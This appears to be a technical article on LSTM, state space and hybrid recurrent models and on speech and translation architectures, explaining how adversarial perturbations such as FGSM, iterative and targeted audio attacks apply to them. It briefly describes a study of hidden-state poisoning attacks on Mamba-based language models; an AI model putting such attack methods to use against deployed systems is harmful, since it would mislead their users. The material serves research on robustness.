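# LSTM and recurrent encoder-decoder models for speech and sequences, and how processing input in order affects attacks on them

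## Recurrent networks, the LSTM cell and adversarial examples

A recurrent neural network processes sequences such as speech, text or sensor readings. It reads one element at a time and after each one updates a vector, the hidden state, which stores information from the elements read so far. The best-known recurrent design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. In the 2010s engineers built speech recognisers and translation systems out of LSTMs, often as an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the input sequence and another produces the output sequence. A different design, the Transformer, later replaced recurrent networks in most language models, but many of the large models of 2025 and 2026 again include layers that carry a state from one element to the next.

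Like other neural networks, recurrent networks can make mistakes when someone deliberately makes small changes to their input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They first studied the problem mostly on image classifiers, which process a whole picture at once. A recurrent network processes its input in order and updates its memory as it goes, and researchers disagree about whether this makes attacks harder, easier or about the same.

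### The recurrence and its unrolling

The simplest recurrent network consists of one equation, applied at every step:

$$s_t = \tanh(U x_t + W s_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, such as a few dozen numbers describing a hundredth of a second of speech or a vector representing a word, and $s_t$ is the hidden state after that step. Training sets the matrices $U$ and $W$, and the network uses the same matrices at every step, so it can handle a sequence of any length. The function tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. A further layer turns the states into outputs. It produces one output per step when the task is to label every step, or a single output from the last state (or the average of all the states) when the task is to classify the whole sequence.

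The state feeds back into its own update, so a diagram of the network contains a loop, and nobody can apply the chain rule of calculus directly to a loop. The standard way out is unrolling, which means writing one copy of the equation per time step. For a sequence of three steps and a starting state $s_0$ this gives

$$s_1 = \tanh(U x_1 + W s_0), \quad s_2 = \tanh(U x_2 + W s_1), \quad s_3 = \tanh(U x_3 + W s_2)$$

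and, after substitution,

$$s_3 = \tanh\big(U x_3 + W \tanh(U x_2 + W \tanh(U x_1 + W s_0))\big).$$

The loop is gone. What remains is an ordinary three-layer network with two peculiarities: every layer has the same weights, and a fresh piece of input enters at each layer. The chain rule now applies, and the effect of the earliest input on the final state is

$$\frac{\partial s_3}{\partial x_1} = D_3 W D_2 W D_1 U,$$

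where $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $1 - s_t^2$, the slope of tanh at step $t$.

In a one-dimensional example with $U = 1$, $W = 0.5$, $s_0 = 0$ and the input sequence 1, 0, 0, the states are about 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18, so the effect of the initial 1 fades. The derivative of $s_3$ is about 0.09 with respect to $x_1$ and 0.97 with respect to $x_3$, so a small change to the last input moves the final state about eleven times as much as the same change to the first. With larger weights, the derivative can grow with the input's distance from the final state instead of shrinking.

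Engineers use this calculation in training to find the derivatives of the loss (the measure of how wrong the output is) with respect to the weights. An attacker runs the same calculation but differentiates with respect to the input. The resulting input gradient gives, for each number in the input, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss.

### The LSTM cell

The LSTM replaces the single equation with a small system. At each step it computes three gates, whose components lie between 0 and 1, and a vector of candidate content:

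$$f_t = \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$g_t = \tanh(U_g x_t + W_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$

It then updates a memory $c_t$ and computes from it an output vector $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

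Here $\odot$ denotes componentwise multiplication, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of each component of the old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into $h_t$. Both $c_t$ and $h_t$ pass to the next step, and "hidden state" can loosely refer to the pair.

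Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the LSTM cell to preserve error signals over long spans, because in simple recurrent networks those signals tend to vanish or blow up as they travel back through time. The cell's memory unit had a connection to itself with a weight of 1, so an error signal could travel back along it unchanged. An input gate protected the memory from irrelevant inputs, and an output gate protected the rest of the network from irrelevant memories. On artificial tasks, the network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

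The original LSTM cell had no forget gate, so its memory only accumulated. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) pointed out that on a continuous stream with no marked end at which to reset the network, the state can grow without limit until the network breaks down. They added the forget gate so that the cell could learn to reset itself. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that engineers start training with a positive forget gate bias, which puts the gate close to 1, so the new cell at first behaves like the original.

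The addition turned out to matter a good deal. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard cell with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better than the standard cell, and the forget gate was one of its two most critical parts, together with the tanh applied to the memory on its way out. (Their standard cell also had "peephole" connections from the memory to the gates, which the equations above omit, as many studies do.)

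The forget gate largely determines how long an attacker's change to an LSTM's memory lasts. If the gates stay the same, each later step multiplies the change by $f_t$. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of the change remains after 100 steps; with 0.5, less than 0.1% remains after 10. In practice, the gates also change, because they depend on the input and on $h_{t-1}$, both of which the attacker influences.

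### State space models and the recurrent layers of current language models

A newer family, the state space models, keeps the idea of a carried state and drops the tanh around it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The update is linear in the previous state. In early members of the family, such as S4, the matrices are the same at every step. Mamba (2023) instead computes them from the input at each step. A Mamba layer calculates a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from $x_t$, and the transition is $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix with negative entries on the diagonal. The step size acts roughly like a forget gate, because a large $\Delta_t$ pushes $A_t$ towards 0 and erases the old state, while a small one leaves $A_t$ near 1 and preserves it.

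Unrolled over three steps from an empty state, the recurrence reads

$$h_3 = B_3 x_3 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1.$$

Each input has its own term, and the product of the later transitions determines how much of an early input remains. The LSTM's memory equation has the same form, with $f_t$ in place of $A_t$, but its gates depend on the previous $h_{t-1}$, so past inputs pass through nonlinear functions at every step. Mamba's coefficients depend only on the layer's current input, which lets a computer process the whole sequence in parallel during training. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) add in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* that the gradient signal still decays in state space models, but far more slowly than in older recurrent networks.

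Few large language models rely on recurrent layers alone. Most that use them are hybrids, which interleave them with attention, the core operation of the Transformer. Attention stores a vector for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and computes a weighted mixture of these vectors at each new position. It can retrieve an exact detail from far back, but it needs more memory and computation as the text gets longer, whereas the state carried by a recurrent layer has a fixed size. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at eleven of the strongest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) as of 22 September 2026. Five of them contain recurrent layers: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three versions of Qwen3.8. All eleven use some form of attention. Tan, Shen and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but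 they took the list from an outside ranking.

Hybrf models were already common in 2025. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Granite 4.0 model with Mamba-2 layers. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) uses Jamba-1.7-Mini, which combines attention with Mamba, and Nemotron-3-Nano, which combines attention with Mamba-2.

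| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Mixed with attention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 2025 | Mamba | 7 to 1 | Le Mercier and colleagues |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 2025 | Mamba-2 | 36 layers and 4 | Bandarkar and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 to 1 | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 | Tan and colleagues |
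| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 34 layers and 11 | Tan and colleagues |

Bandarkar and colleagues call hybrids the leading paradigm among state-of-the-art open-weight models. Five in eleven is a little short of that, but the proportion is rising. Tan and colleagues classify 17 of 27 model releases from 2026 as hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025, though their count includes models that only mix two kinds of attention.

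Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet have "attention" or "net" in their names and no obvious link to Mamba, yet they belong to the same mathematical family. Their state is a matrix $S_t$ that associates keys with values, that is, labels with contents. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the update first decays the old matrix, then looks up what it returns for the current key $k_t$, and corrects that towards the current value $v_t$ by a fraction $\beta_t$. Multiplied out, the rule is

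$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

which is again linear in the previous state, with coefficients that depend on the input. The two differ in the decay $D_t$: Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole memory by a single factor, and Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each feature of the key. An argument about attacks that rests only on the linear, input-dependent update could therefore reach well beyond Mamba, though whether it does is a matter for experiment.

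### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Let $f$ be a trained classifier and $x$ an input that it handles correctly. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the output:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, and the choice of norm depends on the input. It may be the largest change to any single number, the total energy of the change, or the number of steps the attacker altered. For networks that output a sequence, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) replaces the condition with $\|f(x+\delta) - y^*\| < \Delta$, which requires the output to come within a tolerance $\Delta$ of a sequence $y^*$ that the attacker has chosen.

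For a deep network nobody can solve these problems exactly in general, so attacks approximate. Many turn the problem round: they fix a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the perturbation and look for the one within it that raises the loss $L$ the most. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does so in a single step:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f, x, y)\big)$$

The formula follows from the fact that the loss is approximately linear near $x$. Changing component $j$ by $\delta_j$ therefore adds about $\delta_j$ times the $j$-th component of the input gradient to the loss. If no component may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the loss rises most when every component moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The increase is about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. In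 an input with thousands of components, many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the loss.

The weak point of FGSM is the word "near". The network is not linear, and the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of $\varepsilon$. An iterative attack deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$.
2. Compute the input gradient at $x + \delta$.
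3. Add $\alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$ to $\delta$, with a step size $\alpha$ well below $\varepsilon$.
4. Cut every component of $\delta$ back to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
5. Stop if the output is wrong or the budget of steps has run out; otherwise return to line 2.

A hundred rounds take about a hundred times as much computation as FGSM, but they find errors that a single step misses, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence that a model is robust. Neither method needs to be adapted for a recurrent network. Papernot and colleagues note that FGSM applies to a network with recurrent connections as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous.

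### Goals and access

The attacks above are untargeted, meaning that any error counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output. For example, they may want a speech recogniser to transcribe a harmless sentence as a chosen command. The loop is almost the same, except that the attacker computes the loss with respect to the desired output and steps down its gradient instead of up. Success is usually harder because a recogniser can get a sentence wrong in many ways, but only the chosen output counts. Two papers can therefore report very different success rates on similar models just because one counts any error and the other counts only the intended one.

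The attacker's access to the model matters as much. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the input gradient, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. One black-box method is to query the model many times, train a substitute on its outputs, use white-box methods to make adversarial examples for the substitute, and try them on the original model. This method depends on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another. Papernot and colleagues assumed white-box access throughout and left adapting the substitute method to recurrent networks for future work.

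The labels given to attacks can be misleading. Le Mercier and colleagues, for example, call one of their token searches on Mamba a "hard-label black-box scenario", but the search scores each candidate by comparing hidden states, which someone who sees only the model's answers could not read. The term better fits their attacks with ordinary English phrases, which were written without access to weights or gradients.

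Each perturbation discussed so far is designed for one input. A universal perturbation is a single small $\delta$ that changes the model's output on most inputs, so that $f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)$ for, say, nine inputs in ten. It is harder to find and usually has to be larger, but the attacker can then apply it to speech they have not yet heard.

### What changes when the input is a sequence

Image classifiers usually take pictures of one fixed size, but sequences vary in length, which affects how much an attacker can change. The speech clips that Greff and colleagues used had 304 frames on average, one for every 10 milliseconds, with 39 numbers per frame. An attacker could therefore adjust nearly 12,000 numbers in about three seconds of audio. The film reviews in the experiment of Papernot and colleagues had 71 words on average. A limit on the change to each number permits a larger total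 change in a longer recording, whereas a limit on the total change leaves less for each number, so robustness figures for sequences mean little without the lengths.

Order also determines which outputs a change can affect. In a network that reads in one direction, a change at step $i$ has no effect on any output before step $i$. Many speech models add a second network that reads from the end to the start, which lets every input affect every output. Papernot and colleagues used this structure by computing the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of each output step with respect to each input step, for a small recurrent network that mapped ten input steps to ten output steps. They shifted one value at output step 5 and another at step 8 as intended, with important changes to just two values, at input steps 4 and 6. Each output in their artificial data depended on an input one or two steps earlier,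 so the Jacobian showed which inputs to change. They gave an example but no success rates.

Besides altering existing steps, an attacker can insert new ones, such as a burst of sound in a pause or an extra phrase in a document. The original elements stay intact, but those after the insertion move to later positions, and the difference $x^* - x$ is undefined because the two sequences have different lengths. Researchers limit such attacks by the number of inserted tokens or the duration of the inserted sound. Prepending inserts steps at the very start, so a recurrent network receives the genuine input unaltered but starts processing it from a state that the attacker has prepared instead of the usual $s_0$.

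Audio is effectively continuous, so an attacker can change each sample by a tiny amount and follow the gradient directly. This doesn't work directly on text, which is discrete. A model converts each word into a vector, its embedding, and the gradient can show which direction to move that vector, but there is usually no word at the resulting point. Papernot and colleagues addressed this problem in an attack on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Their attack picks a word in the review, searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction the gradient indicates, swaps it in, and repeats until the classification flips. It succeeded on all 2,000 reviews, changing about nine words in each.

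That result is weaker evidence of how fragile LSTMs are than it seems. The reviews came from the training set, which the model had fitted perfectly, while its accuracy on new reviews was only 78%. The attack loop also did nothing to keep the text sensible. It changed "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which a human reader would notice at once. Audio can be changed imperceptibly, but text hardly can, so an attack on text has to limit the number of changed words or the change in meaning, and both limits are harder to put into a formula.

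Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about how recurrence affects adversarial attacks. Some conclude that it hinders the attacker, because the input gradient must pass back through many steps and a perturbation must survive many state updates. Others conclude that it makes no real difference, because an unrolled recurrent network is a deep network and the usual attacks apply to it. A third group concludes that it helps the attacker, because perturbing the input at a few well-chosen steps can corrupt the carried state, on which every later output depends.

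## How speech recognisers and translation models use recurrence

A speech recogniser turns audio into text in several stages, and often only one or two of them carry a hidden state. In some designs the recurrent part processes the audio, and in others it processes only the text produced so far. A small change to the sound affects the output through different computations in each case, so anyone analysing how recurrence affects an attack has to specify which part of the system is recurrent.

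### From a waveform to frames

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the input of DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser they attacked, as 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit integer. An LSTM that read three seconds of speech one sample at a time would need 48,000 steps, so recognisers shorten the sequence first. They cut the recording into short frames and calculate how much energy each frame has in a few dozen frequency bands.

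DeepSpeech uses 50 frames per second. According to the documentation of OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained models, each frame becomes 26 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum on a scale that roughly follows human hearing. Three seconds of speech become 3,900 numbers, which the recurrent network processes in 150 steps. The conversion is differentiable, so an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the individual audio samples, as Carlini and Wagner did.

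The text is much shorter than the audio, perhaps 40 characters for those 150 frames. The training data consist of recordings and transcripts, without labels showing which frames belong to which character, and people speak at different speeds. Recogniser designs differ mainly in how they handle this missing alignment. One solution, attention, came from machine translation.

### The LSTM encoder-decoder and its bottleneck

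A translation also differs in length from its source, and its words may come in a different order. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two LSTMs to translate English into French. The encoder reads the English sentence word by word. Its final state, a vector $v$, becomes the starting state of the decoder, which writes the French sentence one word at a time:

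$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

At each step the decoder computes a probability for every word in an 80,000-word vocabulary. The chosen word becomes the decoder's next input, and the process ends when the decoder produces an end marker. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the product of the word probabilities for the correct translation. There are too many possible sentences to compare them all, so the program uses beam search, which keeps a few partial translations, extends each by every possible word, and discards all but the most probable results. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a model with the same basic structure.

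The encoder had four layers of 1,000 LSTM cells. Each cell has a memory value and an output value, so $v$ consisted of 8,000 numbers regardless of sentence length. On an English–French test set, five such models together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for an older phrase-based system.

Sutskever and colleagues raised their translation model's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6 by feeding in the English words in reverse order. In normal order, the first word of a 20-word sentence is about 20 steps away from the first word of its translation. Reversal puts the two next to each other, though the average distance between corresponding words stays the same. The researchers could not fully explain the improvement, but they believed that a few short connections made training easier. Distance evidently still mattered, even though the LSTM cell was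 designed to preserve signals over long spans.

The decoder's only information about the source is $v$. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, because a long sentence has to fit into a vector of the same size as a short one. They trained a basic encoder-decoder with 1,000 hidden units on sentences of up to 50 words. It scored 17.8 BLEU, and its translations got much worse as sentences got longer. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The model translated the beginning of the sentence well, but its French version of that phrase meant "depending on his state of health".

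With attention, the score rose to 26.8, and translation quality did not drop even for sentences of 50 words or more. The bottleneck may have been tighter than necessary in this experiment. Sutskever and colleagues reported no difficulty with long sentences, but they used a vector with eight times as many numbers and reversed the word order of the source sentences.

Attention works by keeping all the encoder's states, not just the last. Bahdanau and colleagues used a bidirectional encoder, with one recurrent network for each reading direction, and joined the two states at each word $j$ into a vector $h_j$. Before producing output word $i$, the decoder uses its own state $s_{i-1}$ to score every source position, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average:

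$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The scoring function $a$ is a small neural network trained together with the rest of the model. If three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the context vector $c_i$ consists mostly of the first word's $h_j$.

Attention also shortens the gradient's path back to the input. The gradient can go directly from output word $i$ to $h_j$ instead of passing through $v$ and every later encoder step. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) compares attention to skip connections, which let information and gradients bypass parts of a network. If recurrence hinders attackers because gradients must pass through many steps, attention should remove much of that obstacle.

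### CTC and the two versions of DeepSpeech

In speech recognition, unlike in translation, the output comes in the same order as the input, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) uses this. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, trained a network to give every frame a probability for each possible label and for a blank, which adds no text. A sequence with one symbol per frame is called an alignment. To turn it into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank, cc–a–tt becomes "cat". A double letter needs a blank in the middle, so hel–lo becomes "hello", while hello becomes "helo".

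Many alignments reduce to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of symbol $k$ at frame $t$, and $B$ is the merging and deleting operation, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi:\, B(\pi) = y} \ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t), \qquad L = -\ln P(y \mid x).$$

Suppose there are three frames and the symbols a, b and blank (–). Of the 27 possible alignments, five reduce to "ab": aab, abb, a–b, –ab and ab–. If the network assigns a probability of 1/3 to every symbol at every frame, each alignment has probability 1/27. The text "ab" then has probability 5/27, or about 0.185, and its loss is about 1.69. The texts "a" and "b" are slightly more likely, with six alignments each.

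Now suppose the middle frame changes so that b has probability 0.8 and the other two symbols have 0.1 each. The probability of "ab" rises to about 0.211 and its loss falls to about 1.56. In a targeted attack with "ab" as the target text, the attacker looks for changes to the audio that have this effect.

Listing the alignments is impossible for real speech. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives their number as $\binom{T+U}{T-U}$ for $T$ frames and a text of $U$ characters without repeats. This is 5 in the example, but on the order of $10^{40}$ for 100 frames and 50 characters. The algorithm avoids the problem by merging partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text. For "ab" it places optional blanks around the letters and keeps a running total for each position:

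| After frame | First blank | a | Middle blank | b | Last blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Each entry is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to the left of that one. The entry for b also includes the one above a, because an alignment can go straight from a to b without a blank. A complete alignment ends on b or on the last blank, so there are 4 + 1 = 5 alignments. The real algorithm does the same with probabilities instead of counts. It uses only sums and products, so the loss is differentiable.

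In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) used CTC in the recogniser they built at Baidu. Only the fourth of its five hidden layers is recurrent. The first layer combines each frame with up to nine neighbours on each side, and the next two process each time step separately. The recurrent layer runs in both directions, and the fifth layer combines the results before the network computes the character probabilities. Hannun and colleagues left out LSTM cells because calculating their gates at every step would have slowed the network down.

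Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which does use LSTMs. Mozilla's documentation, *DeepSpeech Model*, describes a similar five-layer stack, but its recurrent layer runs only forwards. Results from "DeepSpeech" are therefore evidence about LSTMs only if they come from the Mozilla system.

A well-known weakness of CTC is that the character chosen at one frame has no effect on the probabilities at another, because Graves and colleagues allowed no connections from the output layer back into the network. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which could be written as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is A, the next should probably be A as well, but a CTC network can't use the first letter it outputs to predict the next.

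Engineers usually compensate with a separate language model, which estimates how probable a text is regardless of the audio. Hannun and colleagues searched for the text $c$ that maximises

$$Q(c) = \ln P(c \mid x) + \alpha \ln P_{\text{lm}}(c) + \beta \cdot \text{word count}(c),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants tuned on separate data. This turned the network's "arther n tickets for the game" into "are there any tickets for the game". In such a system, earlier words do influence later ones, but only during the search, after the neural network has finished its work.

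### Listen, Attend and Spell

Chan and colleagues' recogniser, LAS, models the dependence between characters within the network itself. It is an encoder-decoder with attention. The encoder's first layer is a bidirectional LSTM that receives 40 numbers every 10 milliseconds. Three more bidirectional layers follow, each halving the length of the sequence by joining neighbouring pairs of vectors. The encoder thus turns three seconds of speech, or 300 frames, into about 38 vectors.

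The decoder is a two-layer LSTM that writes one character at a time:

$$s_i = \text{LSTM}(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c_{i-1}), \qquad c_i = \text{Attention}(s_i, h), \qquad P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \text{Output}(s_i, c_i)$$

Its loss is the sum of the losses for the individual characters, each calculated with the correct earlier characters $y^*_{<i}$ as input:

$$L = -\sum_i \ln P(y_i^* \mid x, y^*_{<i})$$

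For "triple a", LAS ranked both "triple a" and "aaa" among its best transcripts, since each character depends on those before it.

In training the decoder receives the correct previous characters, but in use it receives its own, so one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Chan and colleagues reduced this problem by training the decoder on its own characters instead of the correct ones 10% of the time. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) fell from 16.2% to 14.1% on Google voice searches. Adding a language model lowered it to 10.3%, which was still worse than the 8.0% of Google's best conventional system. The gain from this change in training suggests that errors were spreading through the decoder, and an error caused by an attacker could presumably spread in the same way.

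The model also needed attention, because without it the model memorised training transcripts and largely ignored the audio. The attention weights usually moved forward through the recording because the model had learned this pattern from ordinary speech. The attention equations do not force the decoder to move forward or to use the whole recording.

LAS can't start transcribing until the recording ends, because its encoder runs in both directions and its attention covers every frame. *A Neural Transducer* (Jaitly, Sussillo and colleagues, 2015) criticises sequence-to-sequence models in general for the same limitation and proposes one that produces output while input is still arriving.

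### The recurrent neural network transducer

An older design also processes the frames in order but, unlike CTC, conditions each output on earlier ones. Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined two networks. An encoder, which he called the transcription network, turns the audio into one vector $f_t$ per frame. A prediction network, an LSTM that has no access to the audio, reads the tokens written so far and produces a vector $g_u$ after $u$ tokens. The model adds the two vectors and converts the result into probabilities:

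$$\Pr(k \mid t, u) = \frac{\exp(f_t^k + g_u^k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(f_t^{k'} + g_u^{k'})}$$

Here $k$ is a token or the blank. Later versions of this recogniser, the RNN-T, replace the addition with a small joint network that takes $f_t$ and $g_u$ as inputs.

Graves uses a recording that contains the word "should" to show what each network contributes. After "sh", the encoder gave high scores to O, U and L, presumably because all three letters belong to the same vowel sound. The prediction network strongly favoured O, and so did the combined output.

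A token moves the model one place forward in the text but leaves it at the same frame, so it can write several tokens for one frame. A blank moves it to the next frame, and a blank at the last frame ends the transcript. Every alignment of $U$ tokens with $T$ frames therefore has $U$ tokens and $T$ blanks. With three frames and the text "ab", there are six alignments: ab–––, a–b––, a––b–, –ab––, –a–b– and ––ab–. If every option has probability 1/3, the text has probability $6/3^5$, or about 0.025, and its loss is about 3.70. The loss is higher than in the CTC example because this model can write any number of tokens, so its probability is spread over far more texts.

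As in CTC, an efficient algorithm merges partial alignments. Let $\alpha(t,u)$ be the probability of reaching frame $t$ with $u$ tokens written. The model gets there with a blank from the previous frame or with a token at the same frame:

$$\alpha(t,u) = \alpha(t-1,u)\,\Pr(\text{blank} \mid t-1,u) + \alpha(t,u-1)\,\Pr(y_u \mid t,u-1)$$

The calculation starts from $\alpha(1,0) = 1$, and the loss is $-\ln\big(\alpha(T,U)\Pr(\text{blank} \mid T,U)\big)$.

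On TIMIT, a small collection of recorded English sentences, Graves's RNN-T got 23.2% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 25.5% for a CTC network with the same structure as its encoder. Graves suggested that the improvement might be modest because the roughly 150,000 training labels were too few for the prediction network, which on its own predicted the next sound wrongly 72.9% of the time.

CTC, LAS and RNN-T calculate their losses differently, but each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. If an attacker reduces the loss of the chosen text below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, that text has more than half of the total probability, so no other text can be more probable. The attack can still fail if the beam search misses that text or a language model changes the ranking.

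### What a late sound can change

In a bidirectional encoder, the backward network carries its state from the last frame to the first, so a click at the end of a recording can change the first letter of the transcript. The effect may be tiny after hundreds of steps.

A streaming recogniser has to transcribe while the person is still speaking, so it can't use a backward network, which starts at the end of the audio. Mozilla's forward-only version needs nine frames of audio after the current one, a delay of 0.18 seconds at 50 frames per second. A change to frame 100 can therefore affect the character probabilities from frame 91 onwards, but not earlier ones. An RNN-T can also stream if its encoder runs only forwards, although Graves used a bidirectional one.

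In OpenVINO's description of release 0.8.2, the program passes the model 16 frames at a time, each with its neighbours, together with the LSTM's state from the previous call. The memory part of that state alone has 2,048 numbers. Earlier audio affects the network's next outputs only through this state and the nine frames of context.

When a network processes audio only forwards, later audio cannot change the probabilities already computed for early characters, but it can still change the early text. A beam search keeps several candidate transcripts, and one that begins differently may score highest once later audio is processed. The early words are fixed only once the program has committed to them.

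### What replaced LSTM encoders

An LSTM must finish one frame before starting the next, so it leaves much of the capacity of parallel hardware unused. Baidu's team had already limited itself to one recurrent layer partly for this reason. Self-attention, which Transformers use, avoids the problem by relating every frame directly to the others. *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models* (2018) applied it to a recogniser based on LAS, and *Self-attention Networks for Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2019) combined it with CTC. The Conformer, a later encoder, adds convolutions, which detect patterns across neighbouring frames.

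LSTMs stayed in use longer in the part of a speech recogniser that produces the text than in the encoder. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three designs under attack, all built around the same 16-layer Conformer encoder. The RNN-T model used an LSTM layer with 1,024 units as its prediction network, and the LAS model used the same kind of LSTM in its decoder, with attention. The CTC model had only a simple output layer after the encoder, so it had no recurrent part. On clean audiobook recordings, the word error rates were 2.6% for RNN-T, 3.6% for CTC and 4.9% for LAS.

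These designs were state of the art in 2021, but they are weak evidence about recognisers released in 2025 and 2026. A model called a "Conformer transducer" may or may not use an LSTM as its prediction network, because "Conformer" describes the encoder and "transducer" describes how the model aligns text with audio. The page for Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech*, the LSTM recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, lists it as discontinued, and its code has been read-only since June 2025.

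### Recurrence over frames and feedback from tokens

The phrase "recurrent speech recogniser" can refer to two different dependences. In the encoder, a state may carry information from one audio frame to the next. In the decoder, each output may depend on tokens that the model has already written. A recogniser can have either one without the other:

| Design | State carried over the input | Earlier tokens fed back |
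|---|---|---|
| Translation model of Sutskever and colleagues | LSTM, one direction | Yes, LSTM |
| Translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues | Gated recurrent network, both directions | Yes, gated recurrent network |
| Baidu's Deep Speech (CTC) | Simple recurrent layer, both directions | No |
| Mozilla's DeepSpeech (CTC) | LSTM, forwards only | No |
| LAS of Chan and colleagues | LSTM, both directions | Yes, LSTM |
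| RNN-T of Graves | LSTM, both directions | Yes, LSTM |
| Conformer CTC of Lu and colleagues | None | No |
| Conformer LAS of Lu and colleagues | None | Yes, LSTM |
| Conformer RNN-T of Lu and colleagues | None | Yes, LSTM |

The table describes the neural networks without a separate language model, which can add a dependence between words to any of them. In a Conformer, an early frame can still affect the vector for a much later one, but self-attention connects the two directly rather than through dozens of state updates.

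Graves studied an RNN-T that transcribed speech into characters, calculating how sensitive the output probability at one point in a transcript was to each part of the audio and to each earlier character. Both sensitivities were visible across the full length of the sequences. A small change to the audio can therefore do lasting damage by altering the encoder's state or by causing a wrong token that affects the tokens after it.

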